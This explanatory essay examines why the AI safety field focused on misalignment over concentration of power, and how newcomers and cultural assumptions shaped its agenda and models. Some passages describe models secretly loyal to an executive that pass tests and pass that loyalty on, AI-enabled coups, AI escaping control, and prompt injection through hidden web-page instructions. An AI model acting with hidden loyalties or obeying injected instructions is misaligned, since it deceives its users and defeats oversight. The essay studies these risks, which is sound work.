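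The early community's indifference to status may not have lasted either. *What just happened?* says that alignment researchers were extremely afraid for years to criticise powerful people in public. Its author admits voting down a critical post for fear of alienating OpenAI. People on a mailing list in the 1990s had little to lose by calling a company dangerous, but a researcher in 2021 might have hoped to work at the company in question.

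## The attention given to misalignment and to concentration of power

Critics' standard example is concentration of power, and headcounts suggest they are right that far fewer people in AI safety work on it than on misalignment. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Extreme power concentration* that it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk that AI will concentrate power, and even fewer full time. The September 2025 tally of the AI safety field counted about 1,100 posts. If "a few dozen" means 40, fewer than 4% of people in the field work on the problem. As of that month, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

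The comparison is rough. The other 96% don't all work on misalignment, since the tally includes posts in governance and advocacy. Some work on misalignment also guards against concentrated power. For example, an auditor looking for hidden goals in an AI model might find one that arose by accident in training or one that somebody at the company put there. Far more people work to prevent concentrated power in general, including judges, competition regulators, election monitors and political scientists, but few of them study what advanced AI would change.

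The shortage of people working on concentration of power is partly deliberate. 80,000 Hours ranks it among the world's most pressing problems but advises most people to keep it in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because nobody yet knows what works and a clumsy attempt could backfire. The small number of people working on it is therefore not enough to show that the research agenda is biased, even though nearly a quarter of the experts in the 2025 Delphi study named power centralization as a top concern.

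### How AI could concentrate power

Powerful people have always used new technology to gain more power, but they have also needed other people's help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who depends on so many people has to pay them, persuade them or at least avoid enraging them. Governments also have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because working citizens pay taxes. If AI systems did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, this reason would disappear, and a general strike would no longer hurt anyone in power.

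AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Suppose an executive trains a model to serve his interests whenever nobody would notice. The model passes the usual tests, and engineers use it to help build its successor, which inherits the loyalty. A few generations later, an army might buy a system that would obey the executive instead of its generals.

The remaining danger is that a company that automated its own research might pull far ahead of its competitors, because better AI would help it build still better AI. In an extreme case, the leader could outgrow the rest of the world. No country currently produces more than a quarter of the world's output. If one that produced a quarter grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce more than 99% of the total after 25 years. This assumes that nobody copies, steals or blocks the leader's technology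 in that time.

Tests for misalignment might catch a model that is secretly loyal to someone other than its official users, because it deceives those users. The tests would do little about one group gaining a runaway lead in AI, or about AI systems that openly obeyed a dictator.

None of this has happened, and 80,000 Hours explains why it might not. AI could improve too slowly for one company to keep a large lead, or competition could give ordinary people access to systems nearly as good as the best. Voters, courts and newspapers would also fight to keep the power they have. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, though past coups needed human soldiers.

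### What the founders wrote

Several of the founders of AI safety wrote about control by a few people. This weakens one possible explanation for the imbalance, that the founders thought only about machines escaping control and later researchers inherited the omission.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. Its programmers would have no more say than anyone else, because he considered them "ordinary shmucks". He also imagined members of al-Qaeda building the system and asked what advice he would give them. They would never accept advice to adopt his values, and he would never accept theirs, but each side might agree that the other should take everyone's wishes into account.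 Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the same advice. He repeated in *What I Think, If Not Why* that programmers shouldn't build in their own favourite causes, such as libertarianism or socialism.

Yudkowsky regarded rule by a few programmers as a real danger, but he thought the choice of a superintelligent system's goal could wait. If nobody knew how to give such a system a stable goal, its builders' intentions would make no difference, and a system built by well-meaning professors would be as deadly as one built by terrorists. He regarded debate about the goal as a tempting distraction from the technical problem, and complained that people used talk of terrorists as an excuse for "screaming about politics". A young researcher could easily have learned from him both that the danger was real and that serious people shouldn't spend much time on it.

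Nick Bostrom discussed the political possibilities more openly in a 2006 essay. He defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. He thought a singleton could prevent wars and arms races, but that if it went bad, all of civilisation would too.

The founders of OpenAI worried about dictatorship too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, co-founder Elon Musk wrote in 2016 that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's official filings that its stated mission in 2016 and 2017 included spreading the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible.

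In September 2017, Musk's colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned him that his proposed company structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", whether under him or under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. But they show that the founders had thought about the problem long before anyone had built such a system.

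OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the 2026 revision calls for democratic decisions about AI, but often replaces promises about OpenAI's own conduct with suggestions for the whole industry.

The founders did think about the danger of concentrated power, which rules out the simplest founder effect, that nobody thought of it. But they may have passed on their ranking of the two problems, which put misalignment first. In January 2018, Brockman urged Musk to put more effort into controlling AI, arguing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Yudkowsky held the same view. The founders also tended to treat concentrated power as a question of who should build the technology. Yudkowsky's safeguard was a design that conscientious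 programmers would choose, and OpenAI's response to a possible dictator at DeepMind was to compete with him. Neither approach required many people to study how laws, contracts or audits could restrain whoever won.

### Why one obedient system is not enough

Some people inside the field argued that it was too narrow. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described the use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of people and AI systems involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or an organisation that acts like one, gives a task to one AI system. They found that most technical research on catastrophic risk dealt with this case.

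Critch and Krueger expected single/single delegation to be short-lived. Outsiders would demand a share of control over a powerful system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, and other companies would copy it. OpenAI's founders had already fallen out over control without having any such system. Critch and Krueger thought that people might manage this situation well, as governments did when they agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they also gave the example of the 2010 "flash crash", which competing investors' trading algorithms caused. They recommended preparing in advance for many people and many systems, and their 29 research directions included ways for several people to share control of one system.

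A contributor to an effective altruist forum had made a related complaint in about 2017. They could name only three people who had researched futures with many competing agents, and suggested that a single superintelligent machine got more attention partly because it was easier to picture. One person replied that competition had always been a standard reason to work on alignment, since without competition people could take their time.

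Neither argument was mainly about dictatorship. Critch and Krueger considered only human extinction and worried mostly that many people and machines would interact badly. The forum contributor feared arms races and ruthless competition, and hoped that some coordinating authority could restrain them. Someone with those fears might welcome a degree of centralisation that alarms other people. So the field's internal critics wanted it to look beyond single AI systems but did little to direct it towards the abuse of power by a system's owner.

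### Other explanations for the imbalance

The founders' ranking could have been reasonable if misalignment was by far the likelier danger. Suppose the first very powerful AI system has a 90% chance of escaping control, and a small group has a 10% chance of seizing power if the system stays under control. The chance of dictatorship is only 1%, so working on misalignment first makes sense. But if the chance of escape is 20%, the chance of dictatorship is 8%. Halving the chance of escape to 10% would reduce the combined danger from 28% to 19%, but it would raise the chance of dictatorship to 9%, because a dictator needs AI systems that obey.

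People could test this explanation by checking whether researchers become more interested in concentrated power as they become more optimistic about alignment, and whether those who remain most pessimistic change their priorities last.

Programmers may also have chosen misalignment because they already knew how to study it. If that is the main reason, researchers should take up the technical parts of work on concentrated power soon after someone describes them. 80,000 Hours considers audits and better security inside AI companies fairly tractable. If so, work on detecting secret loyalties in AI systems should grow faster than work on contracts between AI companies and governments, even if the contracts matter more.

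Others may fear that the remedies would be worse than the problem. If many companies had extremely capable AI, each would feel pressure to skimp on safety, and terrorists would have more chances of getting help with a biological weapon. Having only one developer might avoid both dangers. Tighter government oversight of AI companies could also make it easier for officials to seize power, and detailed research on coups could give ideas to people who want to stage one. 80,000 Hours takes these objections seriously, but points out that some remedies, including audits, don't require anyone to spread dangerous technology. Researchers who mainly feared spreading AI would support those remedies, so if they neglected them too, that fear would not explain much of the neglect.

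Close ties to AI companies could have a similar effect. In their 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had put off raising their concerns because they feared losing Musk and Sam Altman as partners. They had also let the prospect of a financial return influence them, reasoning that their shares were good enough and they didn't need to worry about control. A safety researcher who hopes to work for an AI company has comparable reasons not to publish a study of how its chief executive could take over a government. Misalignment is a more comfortable subject because a company can fund research on it without treating its managers as suspects. Someone could test this explanation by comparing what researchers publish before and after they join or leave a company.

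Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power. Its members raise large sums of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, and favour people who share their concerns for jobs and grants. He doesn't accuse them of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody can get much done without gaining some power. But he thinks the community is more power-seeking than most other advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels such urgency and, partly because of a founder effect, concentrates on elites with similar motives.

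Ngo wrote to explain why the community provokes a backlash, not why it neglected a topic, but people who expect to use power well may also be slow to study the danger of anyone having it. If so, safety researchers would be expected to worry more about rivals gaining power, such as the Chinese government or a careless company, than about people they know gaining it. The OpenAI emails fit this only partly, since the founders feared Hassabis first but eventually confronted one of their own. Ngo recommends more work on preventing excessive concentrations of power, partly because outsiders would be less likely to see that work as a bid for influence.

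These explanations can all be partly true. None requires the field's gender balance or nationality to have caused the difference in attention, though Ngo's relies on people in the field having a similar outlook.

### The shift since 2025

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. If AI gradually took over those roles, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no machine rebelled and no one staged a coup. The result might be rule by a few people or a world that no human controls.

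Three months later, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published "AI-Enabled Coups". They described how a leader could stage a coup using AI systems that were openly loyal to him, systems with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem that April and rewrote it in December.

Researchers who worry about concentration of power have not yet agreed on what they fear. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the December version, describes some of the divisions. Some researchers fear a single ruler, while others also worry about a few thousand people holding unchecked power. Among those who expect a deliberate seizure of power, some mainly suspect the head of an AI company and others a head of state. The field's makeup might matter here, since a researcher in San Francisco whose friends work for an AI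 company may find it easier to imagine a coup by its chief executive than by a president. But nobody seems to have compared researchers' backgrounds with their views on who would seize power.

In a reply to the post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that concentrated power seemed at least as great a risk as an AI takeover. The grantmaker wasn't sure that the old emphasis on misalignment was still justified, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on concentrated power by 2027. Another reader thought the risk was low even if humanity was careless, because in a very rich future, satisfying people's selfish desires would take only a small part of the wealth. That argument depends on whoever gains power wanting to share the rest.

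In 2026, longtermists debated why their community seemed to be paying less attention to extinction and more to concentrated power. One contributor gave several reasons. Alignment looked more promising than it had ten years earlier, since AI models could now infer what people wanted from short, vague instructions. AI was improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too quickly for governments to respond. The US federal government also respected the separation of powers less than it had before.

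The contributor also suspected that some of the shift had little to do with evidence. The turmoil on OpenAI's board had made people more vividly aware of the pursuit of power in AI companies, and campaigners had found that potential allies took dictatorship more seriously than extinction. The contributor still saw a strong case for putting extinction first, because it is permanent, while the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade. Another participant replied that an AI system that took over would probably leave some people alive. On that view, misalignment and dictatorship are both about who controls the future, and the permanence of extinction is a poor reason to rank one above the other.

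If researchers had put misalignment first because they thought it would make everything else irrelevant, growing optimism about alignment would lead them to pay more attention to other risks. But American politics changed during the same years, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Priorities seem to have changed faster than jobs. When 16 people at a February summit on existential security ranked the problems to which they would assign a very capable person, concentrated power came first and misaligned AI second. Yet the participant who ran the survey guessed that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on concentrated power.

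### Who changed the agenda

Many of the people who brought about the shift were already well established in the field. David Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and "Gradual Disempowerment". Davidson and Finnveden had worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *New 80k problem profile* thanks Davidson for his help, along with Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". The field didn't need a different population of researchers to take concentrated power seriously, so its demographics can't have been the main obstacle.

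A more varied field might still have taken up this risk sooner. Kulveit's research group is in Prague, where many people remember communist rule, although that may have had nothing to do with his paper. AI ethics researchers had also been criticising the unaccountable power of AI companies for years. In 2023, a contributor to an effective altruist forum urged AI safety researchers to admit that these critics were right about the source of the danger and join them in opposing the companies.

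The critics were mostly concerned with the power companies already had, such as the power to release a harmful product without anyone's consent. They wrote much less about armies of obedient machines. If the AI safety field had hired more of these critics in 2018, it would probably have had more than a few dozen people working on concentrated power by 2025, but many of those people might have studied monopolies and workplace surveillance instead of coups.

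## Newcomers who changed the agenda

Several groups of outsiders have joined AI safety, and the problems they chose are a rough test of whether new people change the agenda, since nobody can rerun 2018 with different hires. A newcomer might raise a problem that nobody in the field had stated, study a familiar problem in a new setting, or do more of the existing work. For example, a Kenyan lawyer might ask what happens to her country's courts if AI systems write every legal argument. She might instead test whether an American model explains how to make a bomb when asked in Swahili, or look for signs of deception in that model.

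Case histories tend to overstate newcomers' influence, because people remember the ones who changed something. An anthropologist who proposed a project in 2019, failed to get a grant and returned to her old job probably doesn't appear in any account of the field.

### Game theorists and cooperative AI

An AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose two rival countries let AI systems run their missile forces, and each system can hold fire or strike first. If both hold, each country gets 3 points. If only one strikes, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. If both strike, each gets 1. Each system does better for its own country by striking, whether the other holds (4 instead of 3) or strikes (1 instead of 0). So both strike, and each country gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have got if both had held.

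The best-known agenda on such problems is GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe and his colleagues published in December 2020. They wanted AI researchers to study how people and machines can find arrangements that leave everyone better off. This would require AI systems that understand other agents, communicate with them and make commitments they will keep, as well as institutions that encourage cooperation. In the missile example, both systems might hold fire if each could prove that it would do so as long as the other did. Dafoe and his colleagues also warned that systems that cooperate well might use that ability to exclude or coerce everyone else.

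People in the field had already raised the problem. Critch and Krueger had published their research agenda on interactions among many people and many AI systems six months earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, was also working on conflict between AI systems, partly because a powerful system might make terrible threats to get what it wants. Dafoe himself had founded GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

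Most of the money came after the idea and then drew in specialists. According to GovAI, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* lists its first major grant as $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under the game theorist Vincent Conitzer. The foundation's funder, a Swiss non-profit, provided another $3 million. Conitzer was already an expert on games between computer programs, but the laboratory gave him the staff to develop game theory for advanced AI. Work on the topic has continued, and the foundation chose new PhD fellows for 2026.

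### Biologists, physicists and neuroscientists

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other disciplines. Since 2022, its summer fellowship has paired them with AI alignment mentors for about three months. PIBBSS reports that its first 20 fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, four physicists or complex-systems researchers, three biologists and two economists.

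Some of them asked unusual questions. Matthew Lutz, a fellow in 2023, had studied the collective behaviour of army ants. A colony can do things that no single ant can, and he wanted to know whether a group of language models might also have abilities that no single model has. If so, a company that tests models one at a time could miss a danger. Critch and Krueger had made the broader complaint that researchers concentrated on single systems.

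More often, fellows brought new methods to existing problems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the "features" that interpretability researchers extract from a model, each of which seems to represent one concept. He found that certain features tend to appear together, so researchers can't safely treat them as independent. Other PIBBSS alumni founded Simplex, which applies ideas from physics to interpretability. But one fellow in 2023 concluded that some techniques from computational neuroscience might be useless for understanding AI models.

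The programme's design may explain why so few fellows changed the agenda. The first cohort spent six weeks reading about AI risk before the fellowship began, and most fellows worked with a mentor who already had a research programme. This probably helped them do useful work quickly, but it also taught them which problems the field considered important. The organisers, assessing their own programme, judged that at least six to ten of the first 20 fellows made interesting progress.

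PIBBSS also had trouble attracting people who study power and institutions. Its organisers said they had underperformed at reaching legal and political theorists in 2022, and called this a missed opportunity. Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 fellowship, reported that most projects were again about natural rather than social systems. PIBBSS had set out to make AI safety more varied, but by 2024 it saw more work on present-day machine learning, which was closer to the field's main interests. It wanted a better balance of research directions in future.

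### Philosophers, lawyers and security researchers

AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, is the best candidate for a new problem. It concerns how people may treat AI systems, whereas misalignment research is about the harm those systems might do to people. In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with colleagues in neuroscience and computer science, used scientific theories of consciousness to draw up a list of properties to look for in AI systems. A year later Long argued in "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", written with the philosopher Jeff Sebo and others, that companies should start preparing for the possibility that their systems matter morally. Anthropic hired one of the paper's co-authors, Kyle Fish, to work on the subject, and in 2025 it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

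The new topic also complicates older ones. Safety researchers often deceive a model about whether it is being watched, to find out how it behaves unobserved. If the model has interests, they may be wronging it. This concern had a precedent inside the field, as Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an AI system might create conscious simulations and then destroy them. The philosophers of mind added a way to investigate whether AI systems are conscious. Euan McLean, a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, proposed experiments on whether language models can monitor their own thinking, which he hoped would help in the search for consciousness.

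Lawyers have mostly offered new remedies. In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then at OpenAI, began arguing for "law-following AI", systems that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. A president who replaced soldiers with such systems couldn't simply order them to arrest the opposition. But if he controlled the legislature, he might make the arrests legal first. O'Keefe already worked in the field, so he was an insider using his earlier training.

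Gabriel Weil is a clearer case of a newcomer, because the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship helped him move from a law professorship into work on AI risk. He asked how courts could discourage a company from risking a catastrophe so large that it could never pay the damages. He proposed combining strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, with punitive damages, which can exceed the harm it caused. Courts could then make a company pay extra for a small accident that might easily have become a catastrophe. AI safety researchers already knew about the danger, but few of them would have thought of this remedy.

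Computer security researchers changed the agenda. They ask whether an attacker can make a model fail, whereas machine-learning researchers usually measure how often it fails on ordinary inputs. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had backgrounds in security, defeated ten published methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could take control of an AI assistant by hiding instructions in a web page it read.

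*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned security in 2016 but did not include it among its five main problems. By 2025, red-teaming was one of the largest topics in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers. Many machine-learning researchers took up red-teaming once chatbots became popular, so not all of that growth came from newcomers. But security researchers had an established discipline with its own conferences and grants, so they could work on attacks before AI safety funders paid them to.

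### Newcomers from China and Africa

Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, has mainly connected Chinese and foreign researchers. Its founder, Brian Tse, had been affiliated with GovAI. In 2023 Concordia published "State of AI Safety in China", which made Chinese research and policy much easier for English speakers to follow. In 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI. This work gave AI safety researchers knowledge about a country that most of them knew poorly, but they were already familiar with the severe risks.

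The ILINA Program, which began in Kenya, helps Africans enter research on AI safety and governance. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan accepted that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe and asked whether countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help prevent one. They thought these countries might host data centres that train powerful models, supply the workers who produce preference data, or have programmers who make openly released models more dangerous. The countries could also influence international rules, as developing countries had done on climate change and patents. If their governments came to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they might resist limits on it.

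Most earlier research on governing catastrophic AI risk concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu and colleagues helped fill that gap, and GovAI also published a case for including the Global South that autumn. But Abungu and colleagues did not change how the field ranked risks. In its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the ILINA Program even asked applicants how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk.

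The ILINA Program's interests have since broadened. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites work on surveillance and censorship, African AI policy, and threats specific to the Global South that would not exist without frontier AI. A new organisation might reasonably start with problems that established researchers recognise and propose its own once it has a reputation.

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which launched in late 2025, argued that safety teams from similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes when they imagine threats. Its research plans included looking for failures that current tests miss because some groups are scarce in the data. BASE also uses the phrase "gradual disempowerment" for what happens when Black researchers are absent from decisions about AI, which is quite different from its meaning in Kulveit and colleagues' paper. *Creating a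 Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* describes BASE's most developed programme so far, which teaches an existing technical curriculum called ARENA. The course prepares people to work on topics such as interpretability, though a graduate might later raise a problem nobody else has thought of.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship in Cape Town had a similar result. In *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the foundation describes projects on whether AI agents can represent people faithfully in a debate, when they should share private information, and how similar agents might cooperate. The fellows could have done any of these projects in Oxford. The organisers hoped to shape the African safety agenda, but the foundation had chosen the general subject before the fellows arrived.

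### Topics the field has been slow to take up

Marie-Therese Png joined a student group on existential risk at Oxford after becoming interested in poverty through effective altruism. In *Marie-Therese Png*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile, she says she wants to study how AI's risks and benefits fall unequally on rich and poor countries. She worked with DeepMind on whether efforts to align AI represent different parts of the world. She thought discussions of existential risk overlooked disasters and genocides already taking place in the Global South. Since she entered the field by one of its usual routes, lack of access doesn't fully explain why her concerns remained marginal.

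Orembo (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, arguing that the international agenda increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks others. African researchers have also tried to set priorities themselves. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues including Abungu and Adan, proposes an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

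Safety researchers can reasonably leave famine relief to others, but they have less excuse for ignoring harms that AI systems cause, especially where local regulators have little money or expertise.

### Discipline, demographics and money

| Newcomers | Had insiders raised the problem? | What they mainly added | People or money first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | Yes | Theory for a problem that few in the field studied | Idea, then money, then more specialists |
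| PIBBSS fellows | Usually | New methods for the existing agenda | Money, as stipends |
| Philosophers of mind | Yes, briefly | A research programme on a nearly new problem | Mostly people |
| Lawyers | Usually | New remedies for familiar dangers | Mixed |
| Security researchers | Yes, as a side issue | New attacks and a new way of testing | People |
| Concordia AI | Yes | Familiar risks in a new setting | Unclear |
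| ILINA | Partly | Familiar risks in a new setting, with some new questions | People, with limited money |
| BASE | Partly | Training for the existing agenda | People |

In these cases, a newcomer's discipline predicts whether they will add a new problem better than their region or identity does. Philosophers of mind and security researchers came closest to adding one, and they brought methods others could copy. But insiders had already mentioned nearly every problem on the list, and the newcomers' main contribution was often to turn a passing remark into a problem people could work on for years.

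The comparison is unfair to the groups defined by region or identity, because their leaders already had close ties to the field. Two of BASE's three founders had worked at MATS, and Abungu had O'Keefe as a mentor, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Abungu is also a lawyer, so we can't separate the effect of his coming from Kenya from the effect of his legal training. People who had never read the field's forums might have chosen different problems, but they would have been less likely to found an organisation that AI safety researchers noticed.

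These groups also had far less money. BASE raised about $15,000 in 12 months, a thousandth of what the Cooperative AI Foundation received at the start. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and advises BASE, gave $10,000 of BASE's total. When BASE first asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, it planned to raise money for its ethics work separately so that the Manifund donations could go to safety work focused on existential risk. Its founders had wanted to cover both subjects and expected different people to pay for each.

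## Western and English-language assumptions in models and their tests

Critics who say that AI safety treats Western values as the default are often asking whose idea of a good answer the models have learned. Recruiting newcomers who study different risks wouldn't fully address that concern.

Suppose a woman in Jaipur asks a chatbot in Hindi whether to turn down a job in Dubai so that she can look after her father. She mentions that the recruiter wants to keep her passport. The answer she gets depends on choices that other people made long before she asked:

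1. The developer writes down principles for the model. If these put a person's own goals first, the model will probably treat her father's needs as one consideration among several, where her relatives might see a duty.
2. Raters compare possible answers. If every answer on offer tells her to follow her ambitions, the raters can't show that they would have preferred different advice.
3. The developer trains the model on these comparisons, after first training it on an enormous amount of text. If little of that text is in Hindi, the model may understand her less well than it would an English speaker.
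4. Testers decide what counts as a dangerous answer and in which languages to look for one. A tester who knows nothing about labour migration to the Gulf may not check whether the model recognises the request for her passport as a warning sign of forced labour.

### The written principles

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its principles, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, because the best way to respond depends on the user's language, culture and personal preferences. The model should still be objective by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because they seem likely to prefer it.

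In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example in which a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should tell him what both supporters and critics think. This is fairly easy when a dispute has two well-known sides. But if a user asks about a ban on slaughtering cows in India, the model has to decide whether to describe a conflict between religions, between castes, or between farmers and the state. A developer who knows India mainly from English-language news may not notice that the model has left one of these out.

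Respect for human agency also involves a cultural judgement. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide what somebody "really" wants, which protects users from a paternalistic company. But the principle treats the individual as the decision-maker, while the woman in Jaipur may think her family should decide together. She can tell the model so. In an example about comparing job offers, OpenAI allows the model to use priorities the user has mentioned before, as long as it reveals its assumptions and lets the user correct them. Users who don't share the default can therefore change it, but this takes them some extra work.

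Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Amanda Askell wrote most of the company's constitution for its Claude models, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, according to *Claude's constitution*. The document says Claude should be something that people from many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and it warns Claude against flattening the world's diversity. It also says Claude should by default keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself.

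Askell and Carlsmith are philosophers who trained at British and American universities. Their outlook may matter more here than the makeup of the field as a whole, because the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*. But their attention to other traditions supports Harding's view that people can take account of lives unlike their own. A better test would be to ask readers in Jaipur, Lagos and Seoul which passages they would change.

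Neither document reliably describes how a model behaves. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### Asking the public

Developers have also asked the public what the principles should be. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people were likely to disagree. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers using the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience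 and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show that the Model Spec suits every culture. Participants had to be able to read English, which excludes most people in many countries. An average can also hide differences between countries. If Americans agreed with the rankings 90% of the time, everyone else would need to agree only 75% of the time for the average to be 80%. The ranking model was trained on human preference data, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's views. OpenAI acknowledges the language requirement and the model's training as limitations. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements between cultures for future research.

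OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company changed the Model Spec partly in response to the survey, clarifying its guidance on what models should refuse and how they should help people find the truth. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes covered political content. OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences for more freedom to produce tailored political content and erotica. One of its concerns was that someone could use tailored political messages to manipulate people on a large scale. Participants had little reason to consider this risk because they ranked answers to one prompt at a time.

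Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had tried another method in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic later used a principle from the exercise, about respecting disabled people's rights, to train Claude 3. Because all the participants were American, the exercise could make Claude's principles more democratic and still leave them just as American as before.

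### Who compares the answers

Preference data may affect a model's values as much as written principles do, and for years most of it came from a few English speakers. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They found that the ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings they counted.

Researchers at Meta later released a larger dataset called Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare it with PRISM and with a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022:

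| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of answers | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants came from many countries, but almost all of them wrote in English. Each prompt also had only one annotator, so if a Kenyan and a Dane prefer different kinds of answer, they may disagree about values or may have asked about different things. Community Alignment covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, but many people rated the same answers, so researchers can measure their disagreement directly.

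Before collecting the new dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in those five countries, using samples designed to represent each country's population. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and each participant saw 20. For each prompt, the participant chose among four answers. One came from a Meta model, and the researchers had prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

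Most of the prompts tested two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in surveys from around the world. "Traditional" values emphasise religion and custom, while "secular-rational" ones emphasise reason and social change. "Survival" values emphasise economic and physical security, while "self-expression" values emphasise individual autonomy. If a user says she is struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional answer might express hope that her faith will bring her strength, and a secular one might include a reminder that healing takes time.

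In all five countries, people's preferences clustered around the balanced answers but varied widely, so a company can't find out what Indians want by hiring one Indian annotator. "Western values" is also a misleading name for the default, because Americans differ widely too. A religious American, for example, may find a secular answer as unhelpful as a religious Brazilian does.

The models varied much less. When Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts to 21 leading models in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both scales. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

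The 41% figure may understate how well the models suit people. The main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the Meta model's answer, so some of the people most satisfied with an ordinary model had less influence on the result. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the 21 models' answers, and it agreed with their own labels on the prepared answers only 80–91% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

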